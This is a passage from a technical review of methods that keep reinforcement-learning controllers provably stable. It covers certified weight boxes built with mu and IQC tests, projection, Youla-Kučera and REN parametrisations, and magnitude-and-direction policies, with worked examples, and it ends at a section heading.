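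They trained the policy with soft actor-critic, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, for a million steps. The policy chose a target angle for each joint, and a simple inner controller turned the targets into torques. The robot learned to run after about 200,000 steps. They then froze the policy, recorded another 200,000 steps of running, and fitted a linear model to the motion of each joint. The adaptive controller used these models as its reference.

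Vernade and colleagues next halved the damping in all six joints, as lubrication might do. A policy that set the torques directly became much worse at running, and the policy with a fixed inner controller did only slightly better. Performance recovered with the adaptive inner controller, because each joint's controller could replace the missing friction by opposing the joint's velocity. The gait did not have to change. They present these results as curves, without numerical scores.

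The adaptive part adjusted only the gain on joint velocity, with a step size of 10⁻⁷, because larger steps caused instability. A gain was also confined to the range −0.3 to 0.3, which is a form of projection. The paper calls this the gain on joint angle, but that gain is fixed at −1, so it presumably means the velocity gain. Running also keeps the joints moving, which provides information that standing still would not.

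Even so, the method has no proof of stability in this form. The linear reference models cannot reproduce the impacts of the robot's feet on the ground, and the error between robot and model became too large to be useful. Vernade and colleagues therefore reset the model to the robot's actual state at every step and adapted to the one-step prediction error alone. They acknowledge that this change gives up the guarantees that hold for linear plants.

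The test also favoured the method, because the change affected the one property that the inner controller could correct. A broken joint or a heavier body might require a different gait, which a frozen policy cannot learn. Vernade and colleagues did not compare the method with a policy that keeps learning after the change, and they present their method as an illustration, not as the only workable solution.

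## Certifying a region of network weights before learning in it

Projection, one of the repairs from adaptive control, keeps each parameter within a range that an engineer believes is safe. The weights of a neural network have no obvious safe ranges, because the effect of each weight depends on the others. Kretchmar's method computes the ranges with a stability test, which finds, before learning starts, how far every weight can move from its current value with the loop still provably stable. The learner then trains as usual inside those ranges. When a weight reaches the end of its range, learning pauses while the test computes new ranges around the current weights.

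Together the ranges form a box in the space of weights, with one dimension per weight. It is not enough for every point in the box to be a stabilising controller, since stable controllers can make a plant diverge when a learner alternates between them. The test must show that no path through the box destabilises the plant. (The worked examples in this section are again not from the works cited.)

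### A linear stand-in for the network

The available tests apply to a linear system with fixed parameters, connected to components that are known only within limits. A learning network doesn't fit because its tanh units are nonlinear and its weights change. Kretchmar replaces both with bounded unknowns.

As in the test described earlier, each tanh unit becomes an unknown gain γ between 0 and 1:

γ = 0.5 + 0.5δ, with δ between −1 and 1.

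The 0.5 is a fixed gain, and δ is the unknown part. Setting γ equal to δ would also cover the tanh unit, but the range of gains would be twice as wide and include negative gains, which tanh never has. The test would then reject some safe networks.

The stability test replaces a weight w with w(1 + bδ), where b is the largest fractional change the learner may make. It puts the known parts of the loop into one block, M, and all the unknowns into another, Δ. If the loop is stable for every allowed Δ, it is stable with the real network, because the allowed Δ include that network's behaviour. The real network still controls the plant, and this model is used only for the test.

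### The small-gain theorem and mu

The simplest test is the small-gain theorem. Suppose one component never amplifies the energy of a signal by more than a factor η₁, and another never by more than η₂, apart from fixed offsets. Connected in a loop, they are stable if

η₁η₂ < 1.

A disturbance then weakens each time it goes around the loop. The theorem requires only the components' gains, so it holds even if the components are nonlinear or change over time, but it often can't be used to prove that a stable loop is stable.

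One reason is that it treats all the unknowns as a single component. Suppose M multiplies the signal from the first unknown to the second by 0.01, and the signal from the second back to the first by 10. The largest gain in M is 10, so the small-gain test fails if the unknowns can have a gain of 1. But a signal has to pass through both paths to complete the loop, so the gain around the loop is at most 10 × 0.01 = 0.1.

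Mu-analysis takes this structure into account. It keeps the unknowns separate and looks for the smallest combination that would let a signal sustain itself:

μ(M) = 1 / (size of the smallest permitted Δ for which det(I − MΔ) = 0).

In the example, mu is 0.32, the square root of 0.1, and the loop passes. For most systems nobody can compute mu exactly, so the software computes an upper limit. It changes the units of the signals between the components until the largest amplification is as small as possible. In the example, suitable units turn the amplifications of 10 and 0.01 into 0.32 each.

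### Integral quadratic constraints

The small-gain theorem also ignores the sign of a component's effect. The recurrent networks that Knight studied include, as their smallest case, a single unit with state x, input u and weight w:

dx/dt = −x + w tanh(x) + u

With w = −2 and no input, both terms push x towards zero, so the unit is stable. The small-gain test still fails, because the linear part has a gain of 2 for slow signals and tanh has a gain of up to 1.

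An integral quadratic constraint (IQC) can describe tanh more fully. If a component turns a signal v into a signal w, an IQC is an inequality of the form

∫ [v̂; ŵ]* Π [v̂; ŵ] dω ≥ 0,

where v̂ and ŵ are the signals broken down by frequency ω, the star marks the conjugate transpose, and the matrix Π expresses what is known about the component. The loop is stable if the linear part M satisfies the opposite inequality with some margin ε at every frequency,

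[M; I]* Π [M; I] ≤ −εI,

and a few technical conditions hold, among them that M is itself stable. Anderson and colleagues show in their slides how the small-gain theorem fits this pattern. If Π has 1 and −1 on its diagonal, the constraint says that the output has no more energy than the input, and the condition on M becomes |M|² < 1.

For tanh, the output w also has the same sign as the input v and is never larger in magnitude, so w(v − w) is never negative. With the matching Π, the real part of M must stay below 1. For the unit with weight −2, the real part is −2/(1 + ω²), which is negative at every frequency, so the test succeeds. With a weight of +2, the real part would be 2 at zero frequency and the test would fail. That is the correct result, because such a unit drifts away from zero and settles near 1.9 or −1.9.

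Kretchmar took his IQCs from an existing library. The one for tanh uses the fact that its slope is between 0 and 1 everywhere. For a changing weight he used a constraint on a slowly varying number ψ(t), which the slides state as

|ψ(t)| ≤ β and |dψ/dt| ≤ α.

The limit β sets the size of the box, and α limits how fast the learner may move inside it. The Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov lemma converts the infinitely many conditions, one for each frequency, into a single matrix inequality. If software finds a solution to this inequality, the loop is stable, but the test is inconclusive if it finds none.

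### Alternating tests and learning

Kretchmar starts from a fixed controller that already stabilises the plant, and adds an actor with small output weights so that the actor has little effect at first. After a test confirms that this starting network is stable, the procedure alternates between two phases.

In the stability phase, the algorithm gives every weight a range proportional to its current size. It doubles all the ranges together until the test fails, or halves them until it succeeds, and then locates the point where the test starts to fail to within 5 percent. In the learning phase, the reinforcement learner updates the weights after every time step. If an update would take a weight out of its range, the algorithm discards the update and returns to the stability phase. It also returns after a set number of steps, in case the weights never reach the edge of their ranges.

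The ranges were made proportional for convenience. The test can only accept or reject a proposed box, and many boxes of different shapes would pass. If training is about to change mainly the output weights, a box that is long in those directions needs replacing less often, but nobody knows in advance which way the weights will move. Kretchmar suggests that the learner could predict this by extrapolating from its recent path or using the critic's current slope.

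The edge of a box marks how far the proof reaches from the weights at the centre. A new box centred on the edge usually extends further in the same direction, so the edge does not permanently limit a weight. The learner therefore passes through the same weights as it would without boxes, unless it reaches the limit of what the test can prove.

### Five boxes with two weights

Kretchmar's simplest plant has one state variable, its position, which changes at each step by the value of the control signal. The fixed controller outputs a tenth of the tracking error. He used an actor with a single tanh unit, an input weight W and an output weight V so that he could draw the boxes on paper. The actor also had a bias weight, which he left out of the drawing because it is not part of the feedback path.

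Learning went through five boxes. The first ended when V reached the edge of the box. In the second, the weights kept moving in roughly the same direction, with W falling and V rising. In the third, they came close to an edge and then turned back. By then the critic had learned enough to show that the actor had gone too far. The weights moved little in the last two boxes, and training stopped when they had settled.

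For this plant, the safe region can be worked out by hand. With a target of zero, each step turns the error e into 0.9e − V tanh(We). The actor's gain is somewhere between 0 and VW, so the error shrinks at every step if

−0.1 < VW < 1.9.

Because the error shrinks at every step whatever the weights are at that moment, this holds however quickly they change. The largest box with proportional ranges then depends only on the product VW at its centre:

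| VW at the centre | How far each weight can move |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% |
| 1.0 | 38% |
| 1.5 | 13% |
| 1.8 | 2.7% |
| 1.89 | 0.26% |

The boxes shrink because every point in a box has to be safe, including the corner where both weights have grown. Suppose VW is 1 and training keeps raising V alone. The first box lets the product rise to 1.38, and the next four to 1.62, 1.75, 1.83 and 1.86. Each box covers about half of the remaining distance to 1.9, so each test allows less progress than the last, and the product never reaches 1.9.

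Kretchmar's run did not get that far. His plot ends at an input weight of 1.5 and an output weight of 0.7, whose product is 1.05, and he describes all five boxes as well inside the stable region. An exact test would have given every box a corner on the region's edge, so if his description is right, the test he used was much more conservative than necessary.

### How much the learner gained

With three tanh units on the same plant, the actor reduced the squared error over a ten-second test from 33.20 to 11.73. But Kretchmar had deliberately made the fixed controller weak, and raising its gain from 0.1 to 1 would have given the best possible control without any learning.

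The distillation column is a fairer test because the starting controller was a serious robust design. On the altered model that stood in for the real column, the decoupling controller had an error of 0.646 and the robust controller 0.286. Learning inside certified boxes reduced the robust controller's error by 15 percent, to 0.243, and the final weights had a mu of 0.22. The robust controller's error on the original model was 0.257, so learning more than recovered the performance lost to the mismatch. These results come from single runs.

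On a simulated heating coil, which warms the air in a building's ventilation duct, a well-tuned PI controller had an error of 0.526 and left almost no room for improvement. An actor that received only the tracking error made the result slightly worse, at 0.528. A second actor also received the water flow and the outlet temperatures of the air and water. After about two million training steps, it reached 0.518, about 1.5 percent better than the PI controller. This actor produced almost no signal except just after the target temperature changed.

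Kretchmar points out that the PI controller had been tuned to the same model he tested it on. He expected more room for improvement on a real coil, which his group was still building. The group's later slides include measurements from the real heating system but list robust reinforcement learning on it as work in progress.

The method is also hard to start on the heating coil. The PI controller had no stability proof of its own, and the test needs a linear model. A single linear model of this system is accurate only near one operating point, so a certificate for small movements around 45 degrees would give little assurance about a cold start.

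### Steering away from the edge

Knight mapped the certified boxes for the earlier example of a single mass with two network weights. They too were smallest near the edge of the stable region. He regarded this as the main practical obstacle. Training often pushes the weights towards the edge, and the learner then spends most of its time on stability tests.

These tests require a lot of computation. The matrix inequality contains an unknown matrix whose number of entries grows with the square of the number of state variables, n. Knight puts the work for standard solvers at order n⁶ per step, so doubling n multiplies the work by about 64. He found that another type of solver, the augmented Lagrangian method, was much more efficient, and timed his tests on recurrent networks with up to 30 units. The actor for the distillation column had only 20 weights, whereas a layer that connects 256 units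 to another 256, a common size in reinforcement learning today, has 65,536.

His remedy was to use the upper bound that an IQC test can give, besides its verdict, on how strongly the loop amplifies its inputs. This bound rises steeply near the edge of the region. On the one-state plant above, a simple bound of this kind stays at 10 for products VW from 0 to 1.8, because a large error saturates the actor and leaves only the weak fixed controller acting on the plant. Beyond 1.8 the bound is 1/(1.9 − VW), which gives 20 at 1.85 and 100 at 1.89. Adding a small push down the slope of the bound to each update hardly affects the learner in the middle of the region but turns it away before it reaches the edge. Kretchmar had proposed combining the critic's gradient with a stability gradient in this way, and Knight worked out how to compute the stability gradient from the solution of the matrix inequality.

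The learner also has to solve many smaller problems to keep the bias up to date. On the plant with two masses, the biased learner described earlier still tracked slightly better than the unrestricted one. But it accepted each update if the new weights were provably stable. A series of such checks gives a weaker guarantee than a certified box, because it does not cover the transition from one set of weights to the next.

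The bound on amplification is also useful for protecting hardware. In both dissertations, stability means that a finite disturbance produces a finite response, so a loop that amplifies disturbances a hundredfold counts as stable even though it could break a machine. An engineer who has to protect the machine should set a limit on amplification and shrink the box until every controller in it stays below that limit.

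### Limiting slopes and projecting updates

Later researchers found ways to avoid computing a new box every time a weight reaches an edge. In *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning*, Ming Jin and Javad Lavaei (2018) limit the controller's behaviour instead of its weights. They bound how strongly each output may respond to a change in each input, then solve one optimisation problem to check that every controller within those bounds keeps the plant stable. On the one-state plant, any addition to the fixed controller is safe if it is zero at zero error and its slope stays between −0.1 and 1.9, regardless of how many weights it has. They tested the approach in simulation on aircraft flying in formation and on frequency control in a power grid.

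The learner then has to keep the network's slopes within the bounds, but the steepest slope of a large network is hard to find. Multiplying together each layer's largest amplification gives a quick estimate, but this can greatly overstate the steepest slope and so restrict the learner more than necessary.

Fangda Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems*, used projection. The learner takes an ordinary policy gradient step, and if the new weights are outside the certified set, the algorithm replaces them with nearby weights inside it. A learner at the edge of one of Kretchmar's boxes has to stop, whereas a projected learner can move along the edge towards a better controller. Knight had also used projection, but to produce a stable initial network.

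Finding the nearest point is easy only if the set is convex, and the full set of stabilising controllers generally isn't. Gu and colleagues therefore rewrote the controller in other variables and derived convex conditions from integral quadratic constraints (IQCs). These conditions guarantee stability but exclude some stabilising controllers. In their simulations, the method learned stabilising controllers from fewer samples than plain policy gradient and ended with better performance. The method still has to solve an optimisation problem during training, which the parametrisations in the next section avoid.

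### Whether mu covers changing weights

Kretchmar proves his theorem on changing weights twice, once for a mu test and once for IQCs. The mu proof requires a test that allows the unknowns to be nonlinear and to change over time. The Matlab software he used allows only fixed, linear unknowns, and he acknowledges that its guarantee does not extend to his networks. This affects his main result, because he certified the distillation column with the mu test.

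The problem comes from the change of units that makes mu less cautious than the small-gain theorem. Matlab sets the units separately at each frequency. This is valid for a fixed linear component, which turns a 3 Hz signal into another 3 Hz signal. But if a weight itself varies at 1 Hz, a 3 Hz signal comes out at 2 and 4 Hz, where the test may have used different units, so the test no longer tracks the signal's energy correctly. A tanh unit also moves energy between frequencies. Using the same units at every frequency would solve the problem. Kretchmar describes such a test but had no software for it. With only one unknown in the loop, there are no relative units to choose, and the mu test reduces to the small-gain theorem, which does cover changing components, but his tests of changing weights always had several unknowns.

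Every fixed proportional gain between −0.05 and 1.95 stabilises the mass on a spring, but switching between two of these gains can make it unstable. A controller that repeatedly uses a gain of 1.9 for five steps and then 0.5 for eight makes the oscillation grow by 35 percent every 13 steps. It pulls hard while the mass returns to the centre and weakly while the mass moves away, much as a child pumps a swing.

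Matlab's mu test would reject a range from 0.5 to 1.9 for this plant, with a mu of about 3.7, because it also allows the unknown gain to shift the signal in time. This extra strictness may be why Kretchmar found the test a good indicator in practice, though he notes that one can construct systems that pass it and are quite unstable. A mu below 1 from this software is therefore good evidence that a learning network is safe, while a solution to the IQC problem is a proof, provided its assumptions hold.

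One of those assumptions is the limit α on how fast the weights change. The published algorithm checks that each weight stays within its range but not how fast it changes, which depends on the learning rate and the size of the updates. The update for an input weight is proportional to the tracking error, so a large disturbance could produce an unusually large change. The flattening of tanh usually counteracts this, but a cap on each update would enforce the limit.

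The proof also covers only one box at a time. If each box has its own Lyapunov function, every move to a new box can raise the function's value, as in the switching problem in the previous section. With five boxes, the total increase is limited, and the last certificate ensures that the plant eventually settles. A learner that keeps creating tiny boxes near the edge has no such guarantee unless it waits between boxes or all the boxes share one Lyapunov function, as they can on the one-state plant.

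### Whether the real plant is inside the model

Even a complete proof applies only to the plants the model allows for. On the one-state plant, the certified limit for VW is 1.9 if the actuator has exactly the assumed strength. If the actuator could be up to 20 percent stronger, the limit falls to 1.57. If the real loop has one extra time step of delay, which is 0.01 seconds here, even a fixed gain is safe only up to 0.9. A controller with VW = 1.5 would pass the test on the original model, but on the delayed plant its small oscillations would grow by 26 percent per step.

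An engineer can include such errors in the test by adding them to Δ along with the tanh units and the weights. The more errors the certificate covers, the smaller the boxes in which the learner can adjust the weights. Robust control has the same trade-off. The adaptive controllers that Rohrs and colleagues criticised failed because their proofs left out this kind of unmodelled behaviour.

The distillation column's certificate may not have covered the valve errors that made the column hard to control. Kretchmar's diagram of the test appears to have unknowns only for the tanh units and the two layers of weights, as in his simpler tasks, and none for the two valves. If the test left out the valve errors, it certified the learned controller for a single column. Good performance on the altered copy shows only that the controller worked for the combination of valve errors it had trained on. If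 the valves had drifted the other way during training, the certificate would not have applied.

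## Controller families whose every member is stabilising

Certified boxes and projection both require checks on the weights during learning. A learner can do without these checks if its parameters can describe only stabilising controllers. For example, a filter that multiplies its one internal state by a number a at each step is stable if a is between −1 and 1. If the learner adjusts θ and sets a = tanh θ, every value of θ gives a stable filter, so ordinary gradient descent can take steps of any size. Shimizu and colleagues did something similar for the mixing vessel when they chose equations that keep its speed bounded for every positive setting.

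A stable filter can still destabilise a plant once the two form a loop. The Youla–Kučera parametrisation, which Youla's group and Kučera published at about the same time in the 1970s, solves this problem for linear plants. It turns every stable filter into a stabilising controller. (The worked examples in this section are again not from the works cited.)

### Feeding back only the prediction error

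Suppose the plant is linear and stable by itself. Write P for the effect of the control signal u on the measured output y, and d for the effect of disturbances, so that y = Pu + d. The controller contains a copy of P that receives the same control signal and predicts an output of Pu. Subtracting the prediction from the measurement gives the prediction error

s = y − Pu = d.

The control signal has cancelled out. The controller subtracts s from the target r and passes the result through a stable system Q:

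u = Q(r − s) = Q(r − d)

y = PQ(r − d) + d

Q's input does not depend on its output, so Q adds no feedback loop that could become unstable. P and Q are both stable, so bounded targets and disturbances produce a bounded control signal and a bounded output.

Lawrence, Loewen and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing reinforcement learning control*, write the same family as an ordinary feedback controller that acts on the tracking error, u = K(r − y), with

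K = Q / (1 − QP).

The family contains every linear stabilising controller. Solving for Q gives Q = K/(1 + PK), which is the response of the control signal to the target in the loop with K. If K stabilises the plant, this response is stable, so K corresponds to a stable Q.

As an example, take a plant whose deviation shrinks by 10 percent per step when nothing acts on it:

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t) + w(t),

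where w is a disturbance. The copy follows the same equation without w, so the prediction error obeys s(t+1) = 0.9s(t) + w(t), whatever the control signal is. Let the target be zero and Q a plain gain q, so that u = −qs. An ordinary proportional controller with a gain of 100 would multiply the deviation by −99.1 at every step. With q = 100 the loop is stable, because the prediction error dies away and the control signal dies away with it.

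### Changing Q while the plant runs

The cancellation also protects the plant during learning. In the example, switching q does not affect the prediction error, so even if the learner switched q between 0 and 100 at every step, the control signal would never exceed 100 times that error. Ordinary controllers lack this protection. Alternating between controllers A and B, for example, made the plant diverge.

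But Q's output must stay bounded while Q's parameters change. A plain gain meets this condition, as does a weighted sum of the last ten prediction errors if the weights are bounded. A Q with a lasting internal state may not, because that state could grow without limit if it followed the matrices of A and B in turn, even though each version of Q is stable. With such a Q, the learner should either update between runs and reset Q's memory, or wait between updates as it would with any other switched system.

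### When the model is wrong

Suppose the real plant is P + D, where D is the model error. The prediction error is then

s = Du + d,

which depends on the control signal, so D and Q form a loop. Let g_D and g_Q be the largest factors by which D and Q can amplify a signal, with signal size measured as the square root of the energy up to some time. With a target of zero, the size of u is at most g_Q times the size of s. The size of s is at most g_D times the size of u, plus the size of d. Combining the two gives

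‖s‖ ≤ g_D g_Q ‖s‖ + ‖d‖.

If g_D g_Q < 1, then ‖s‖ ≤ ‖d‖ / (1 − g_D g_Q), so a finite disturbance has a finite effect. This is the small-gain theorem again, and it holds even if Q is nonlinear or changes during learning. The worse the model, the less gain the learner may use. The guarantee also weakens as g_D g_Q approaches 1, and at 0.9 the prediction error can be ten times as large as the disturbance.

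In the example, suppose the actuator is 20 percent stronger than the model assumes. A constant control signal of 1 then produces a prediction error of 2, so the small-gain theorem requires Q's gain to stay below 0.5. For a fixed q, the loop is stable when q is between −0.5 and 9.5. The small-gain limit is exact for negative gains but far too strict for positive ones, because the theorem does not account for the gain's sign.

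This limit is strict largely because the model error is largest for slow signals. A fixed filter in front of Q can relax it. If the filter passes on s(t) − 0.9s(t−1) instead of s(t), the model error contributes only 0.2 times the last control signal, so the learner may use gains up to 5 on the filtered signal. A gain of 0.9 would bring the deviation to zero in one step if the model were exact.

### Plants that are unstable by themselves

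A plain copy of the plant does not work if the plant is unstable. On the one-state plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), any mismatch between the plant and its copy grows by 20 percent per step, and setting Q to zero would leave the plant uncontrolled.

The controller therefore needs a base controller that already stabilises the plant, and an observer, which is a copy that corrects its estimate from the measurements. Wang, Barbara and colleagues (2021), in *Learning over All Stabilizing Nonlinear Controllers for a Partially-Observed Linear System*, use the form

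x̂(t+1) = Ax̂(t) + Bu(t) + Ls(t)

u(t) = −Kx̂(t) + Q(s(t)),

where x̂ is the estimated state, A and B describe the plant, and s is the measurement minus its predicted value. The engineer chooses the gains K and L so that the base loop and the observer are both stable. On the one-state plant, K = L = 1 makes the prediction error obey s(t+1) = 0.2s(t) + w(t). The control signal has cancelled again, so every stable Q gives a stable loop.

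Wang and colleagues prove this for nonlinear Q under a stronger notion of stability than boundedness, in which the effect of the starting state decays exponentially and similar disturbances produce similar responses. They also prove the converse, that every controller that gives the loop these properties can be written in this form. To find the Q for a given controller, they connect that controller to the observer, treat the prediction error as an outside input, and subtract the base controller's signal from the given controller's output. The connected system has the same equations as the real loop under particular disturbances, so it is stable too.

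*Parameterizing robust manipulator controllers under approximate inverse dynamics* (Friedrich and Buss, 2019) gives the small-gain condition for plants that need a base controller. It expresses the difference between plant and model as a stable system S, which forms a loop with Q. All controllers with a Q gain up to g_Q stabilise all plants with an S gain up to g_S if and only if g_Q g_S < 1. An engineer who knows only these two gains therefore can't relax the limit. S depends on both the model and the base controller, so the choice of base controller affects how large a Q gain the learner can safely use.

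For robot arms whose controller uses a rough model to cancel inertia, friction and gravity, the condition means that safe improvement is possible only if the relative error in the inertia is below 1. For a single joint, the assumed inertia must be less than twice the true one.

### Learning Q on process loops and a robot arm

The choice of parametrisation matters even when the controller is linear. *Feedback controller parameterizations for reinforcement learning* (Roberts, Manchester and Tedrake, 2011) compares four linear parametrisations, all trained with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, on a reaching task with a linear model of a flexible arm. Some natural choices performed very poorly, while the Youla form had advantages in robustness and performance.

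Lawrence and colleagues replace the model with recorded data. They apply a varied input to the plant and cut the recording into overlapping windows. For a linear plant without noise, a weighted sum of these windows reproduces any new stretch of operation of the same length. The controller finds the weights that reproduce the latest stretch, then predicts the next output by applying them to the same windows shifted by one step. The method assumes a stable linear plant with one input and one output, and an upper limit on its number of state variables.

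Noise can make these predictions diverge even when the plant is stable, particularly if the recording is short. Lawrence and colleagues prove that this tendency almost certainly vanishes as the recording gets longer, if the input stays informative. In a test that tuned a PI controller over 100 episodes, a standard learner often destabilised the system and struggled to recover. The learner restricted to stabilising controllers did not have this problem.

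Most of the evidence for these families comes from simulation, but in *A robust stability approach to robot reinforcement learning*, Friedrich and Buss (2017) tested the approach on a real robot arm with two joints. They built the controller family around a simple controller for each joint, using little knowledge of the arm, and let the learner compensate for model errors and disturbances. According to Lawrence and colleagues, the learner optimised the arm's tracking while handling nonlinear behaviour that the crude model left out. A two-jointed arm with a working base controller is fairly easy to control, so this test does not show how well the approach would work on hardware that is unstable or hard to model.

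### Recurrent equilibrium networks

To use a neural network as Q, the learner needs a network that is stable for every setting of its weights. The recurrent equilibrium network (REN) was designed for this purpose. It connects a linear system with memory to a layer of activation functions such as tanh. The units in this layer may depend on one another, so computing the network's output may require solving an equation at every step. The learner adjusts an unrestricted list of numbers instead of the weights themselves. A smooth formula converts any such list into weights that make the network stable, much as tanh θ did for the single filter.

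*Youla-REN* (2021) first combined these networks with the Youla form. Wang and colleagues then tested the combination in simulation on a linear model of a cart balancing a pole. They compared it with networks that received the raw measurements and with Gu and colleagues' projection method. One task had a quadratic cost, and another also heavily penalised control signals above 2. Over ten random starts, the Youla-REN reached the lowest final cost in the fewest training rounds.

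The Youla-REN also needed much less computation than projection. With 20 neurons, a training round took 0.03 seconds, compared with 0.64 for projection. With 140 neurons, it took 0.18 seconds, compared with 36.76. Programming languages may explain part of the gap, since the projection used Python routines and everything else ran in Julia, but they are unlikely to explain why the time rose 57-fold for projection and only sixfold for the Youla-REN.

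Wang and colleagues also trained the controllers by random search, which shifts the parameters at random and compares the resulting costs. A shifted controller can make the plant unstable, as happened with the one-state plant near the edge of its stable range. Every shifted Youla-REN is stabilising, so Wang and colleagues suggest that the method could suit learning on hardware. However, each gradient estimate used 40 directions, two shifts per direction and 10 starting states, or 800 runs. A run in the quadratic task lasted 4 simulated seconds, so each update on a real cart would take about 53 minutes, plus time for resets.

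*React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the Youla form with what it calls a residual policy, in which the network receives the raw measurements and adds its output to a base controller's, as Kretchmar's actor did. The first comparison used a classic control problem whose best controller lies very close to the edge of stability. The residual policies often became unstable during training. Some later ones looked stable over the 100-second training runs but diverged in longer tests. The Youla-REN converged smoothly and remained stable in the long tests, as the theory predicts.

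Another experiment varied the mass of a pole on a cart between 0.14 and 0.35 kilograms, so that no single model was exact. Barbara and colleagues limited the gain of Q with the small-gain condition and a filter. They limited a residual policy in the same way, and it performed much worse. Their published settings allowed the Youla network about 230 times as much gain as the residual one at every frequency. The small-gain condition permits far more gain in the Youla form because the control signal affects the prediction error much less than it affects the raw measurement.

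Barbara and colleagues also trained ordinary networks without a base controller on this task. The cost spiked throughout training, even after it seemed to have converged, because training kept producing destabilising policies. Some of these networks matched the Youla-REN's cost, but only after many more training rounds, and the best one was unstable in longer tests. They acknowledge that longer training runs and more tuning might have produced stable networks. The Youla-REN also started with a base controller and a model that the ordinary networks lacked, so the comparison shows the value of this prior knowledge as well as of the parametrisation.

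A family of stabilising controllers also keeps the loop stable when the cost function favours instability, as the heavily discounted costs described earlier do. In one of Barbara and colleagues' tests, the cost penalised only the control signal, so doing nothing would have minimised the cost but let the plant become unstable. The Youla-REN reduced the cost well below the base controller's while keeping the loop stable.

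### The magnitude-and-direction parametrisation

A simple controller can require a more complicated Q. On the stable plant x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t), the ordinary controller u = −0.9x removes a deviation in one step. To match it, Q must output −0.9 times the current prediction error plus 0.81 times the previous one, so it needs memory. If Q is only a constant gain, the best choice reduces the sum of squared deviations from 5.3 without control to 2.9, while the ordinary controller reduces it to 1. A family that contains every stabilising controller in theory can therefore lose good ones when the designer picks a small or unsuitable network for Q.

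Furieri and colleagues raise this problem for nonlinear plants, where Q would have to compute how past disturbances led to the present state. They also note that, under their broad definition of stability, no known network can approximate all stable systems and only stable ones. But Wang and colleagues prove that RENs can approximate any Q within their stricter class, for inputs of limited size.

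The magnitude-and-direction (MAD) parametrisation lets a network react to the state directly. On a stable or pre-stabilised plant, it sets the control signal to

u(t) = |M(w)(t) + a(t)| · D(t).

M is a stable system that receives the reconstructed disturbances w, and a(t) is a decaying signal that depends on the starting state. Together they set the largest permitted size of the control signal. D(t) is the output of an ordinary network that takes the current state as input, and a final tanh keeps the size of D(t) from exceeding 1.

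Stability follows from this limit on D. If the disturbances have finite energy, so does M's output. The control signal can't be larger than the magnitude term, so it also has finite energy, and a stable plant then has a finite response. This holds for any weights in the direction network, so the learner can change them freely. With an exact model and an unrestricted choice of stable M, the family contains every stabilising policy.

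With a model error of gain g_Δ, Furieri and colleagues prove stability if M's gain satisfies

g_M < 1 / (g_Δ (g_F + 1)),

where g_F is the plant's gain from inputs and disturbances to its state. If the actuator of the plant above is 20 percent stronger than the model assumes, g_Δ is 0.2 and g_F is 12, so g_M must be below 0.38. A direct calculation for this plant allows any gain below 5. The general condition is stricter because it allows for model errors that grow with the state, and this one depends only on the control signal.

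Without a model, an engineer can't reconstruct the disturbances and has to leave out M. The remaining policy, |a(t)| · D(t), is stabilising on any stable plant, but a(t) decays. If it shrinks by 1 percent per step, less than 1 percent of it is left after 500 steps, and the base controller must handle later disturbances almost alone. This version therefore suits a short task, such as driving to a goal, better than a process that runs for months.

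Furieri and colleagues tested both versions on two simulated vehicles that had to swap sides through a narrow corridor without hitting each other or the obstacles. A simple proportional controller took the vehicles to their goals but did not avoid collisions. They trained the policies with DDPG, a common actor–critic method, for up to 3,000 episodes. The full MAD policy had about 1,900 parameters, and the standard network used for comparison had about 450.

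The vehicles' paths crossed in training, and a further test swapped their starting areas so that the paths no longer had to cross. Both MAD versions matched the standard network on both tasks, and on the new one they did much better than a policy that reacted only to disturbances. Knowing the model made training faster. The results show that the restriction reduced performance only slightly on this task. They plot improvement over the base controller and do not count unstable episodes, so the case for stability rests on the proof. The proof does not cover collisions, which training only penalised.

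The memory in M and a(t) makes future cost harder for the critic to estimate. A standard critic bases its estimate on the plant's state and the control signal, but when the controller has memory, the same plant state can lead to different futures. Furieri and colleagues use the usual remedy of adding the controller's internal state to the critic's input, which gives the critic more to learn. Lawrence and colleagues avoid recurrent networks partly to make their method easier to combine with standard algorithms. Wang and colleagues used training methods that need no critic.

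### Stable loops that still behave badly

All of these guarantees allow large overshoots. On the plant x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t), with a gain of q = 100 on the prediction error, an initial deviation of 1 grows to about 387 before it dies away, compared with a peak of 3.5 when q = 1. Free parameters can also make decay very slow. In the filter with a = tanh θ, setting θ = 5 gives a = 0.99991, so the internal state takes about 12,000 steps to fall to a third of its initial value. An engineer protecting a machine still needs to limit Q's gain, even if the model is exact.

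A nonlinear plant can behave worse. Barbara and colleagues give the example

x(t+1) = 0.5|x(t)| + u(t) + w(t),

with a plain copy as the observer and a Q that outputs 2.5 − 5s when s is above 0.5 and zero otherwise. Because of the absolute value, the control signal no longer cancels out of the prediction error. They show that under a constant disturbance of 2, different starting states lead to motions that never come together. With a reference of zero, their equations make the plant settle at −1.44 from one of their starting points. From the other, it cycles through about 6.3, −0.9 and −9.3 every three steps. This is a limit cycle, although the plant, the observer and Q are each stable.

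Barbara and colleagues prove that such motions stay within a distance proportional to the size of the disturbance. A tighter limit on Q's gain restores the stronger kind of stability. If the sensors measure the whole state, predicting each state from the last measured one also restores it, because the prediction error then equals the disturbance.

For other nonlinear plants, the learner may have to restrict the controller's parameters. *Synthesis of Stabilizing Recurrent Equilibrium Network Controllers* (2022) covers plants whose nonlinear parts stay between two straight lines, but its guarantee requires such restrictions. Its tests include a simulated inverted pendulum.

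Actuator limits are a further difficulty on unstable plants. A large signal from Q can use up the actuator range that the base controller needs, and the linear proof does not account for this.

The base controller may also work only near one operating point. *Characterizing all locally exponentially stabilizing controllers* (2026) notes that engineers often design it from a linear approximation, and that controllers that stabilise a nonlinear plant from every state are rarely available. It therefore describes the controllers that stabilise the plant locally, as a linear controller plus a learnable Youla part. With only a local guarantee, overshoot can affect stability as well as performance, because a large enough overshoot can carry the plant out of the region where the guarantee holds.

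## Restricting the learner's actions while the plant runs

Another approach leaves the policy unrestricted and checks each action before it reaches the plant. The actor can be any network, trained by any algorithm, and it can propose anything, including random exploration. A separate rule decides what the plant receives, and the guarantee is only as good as the knowledge of the plant behind that rule. (The worked examples in this section are again not from the works cited.)

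### Actions that all lower a Lyapunov function

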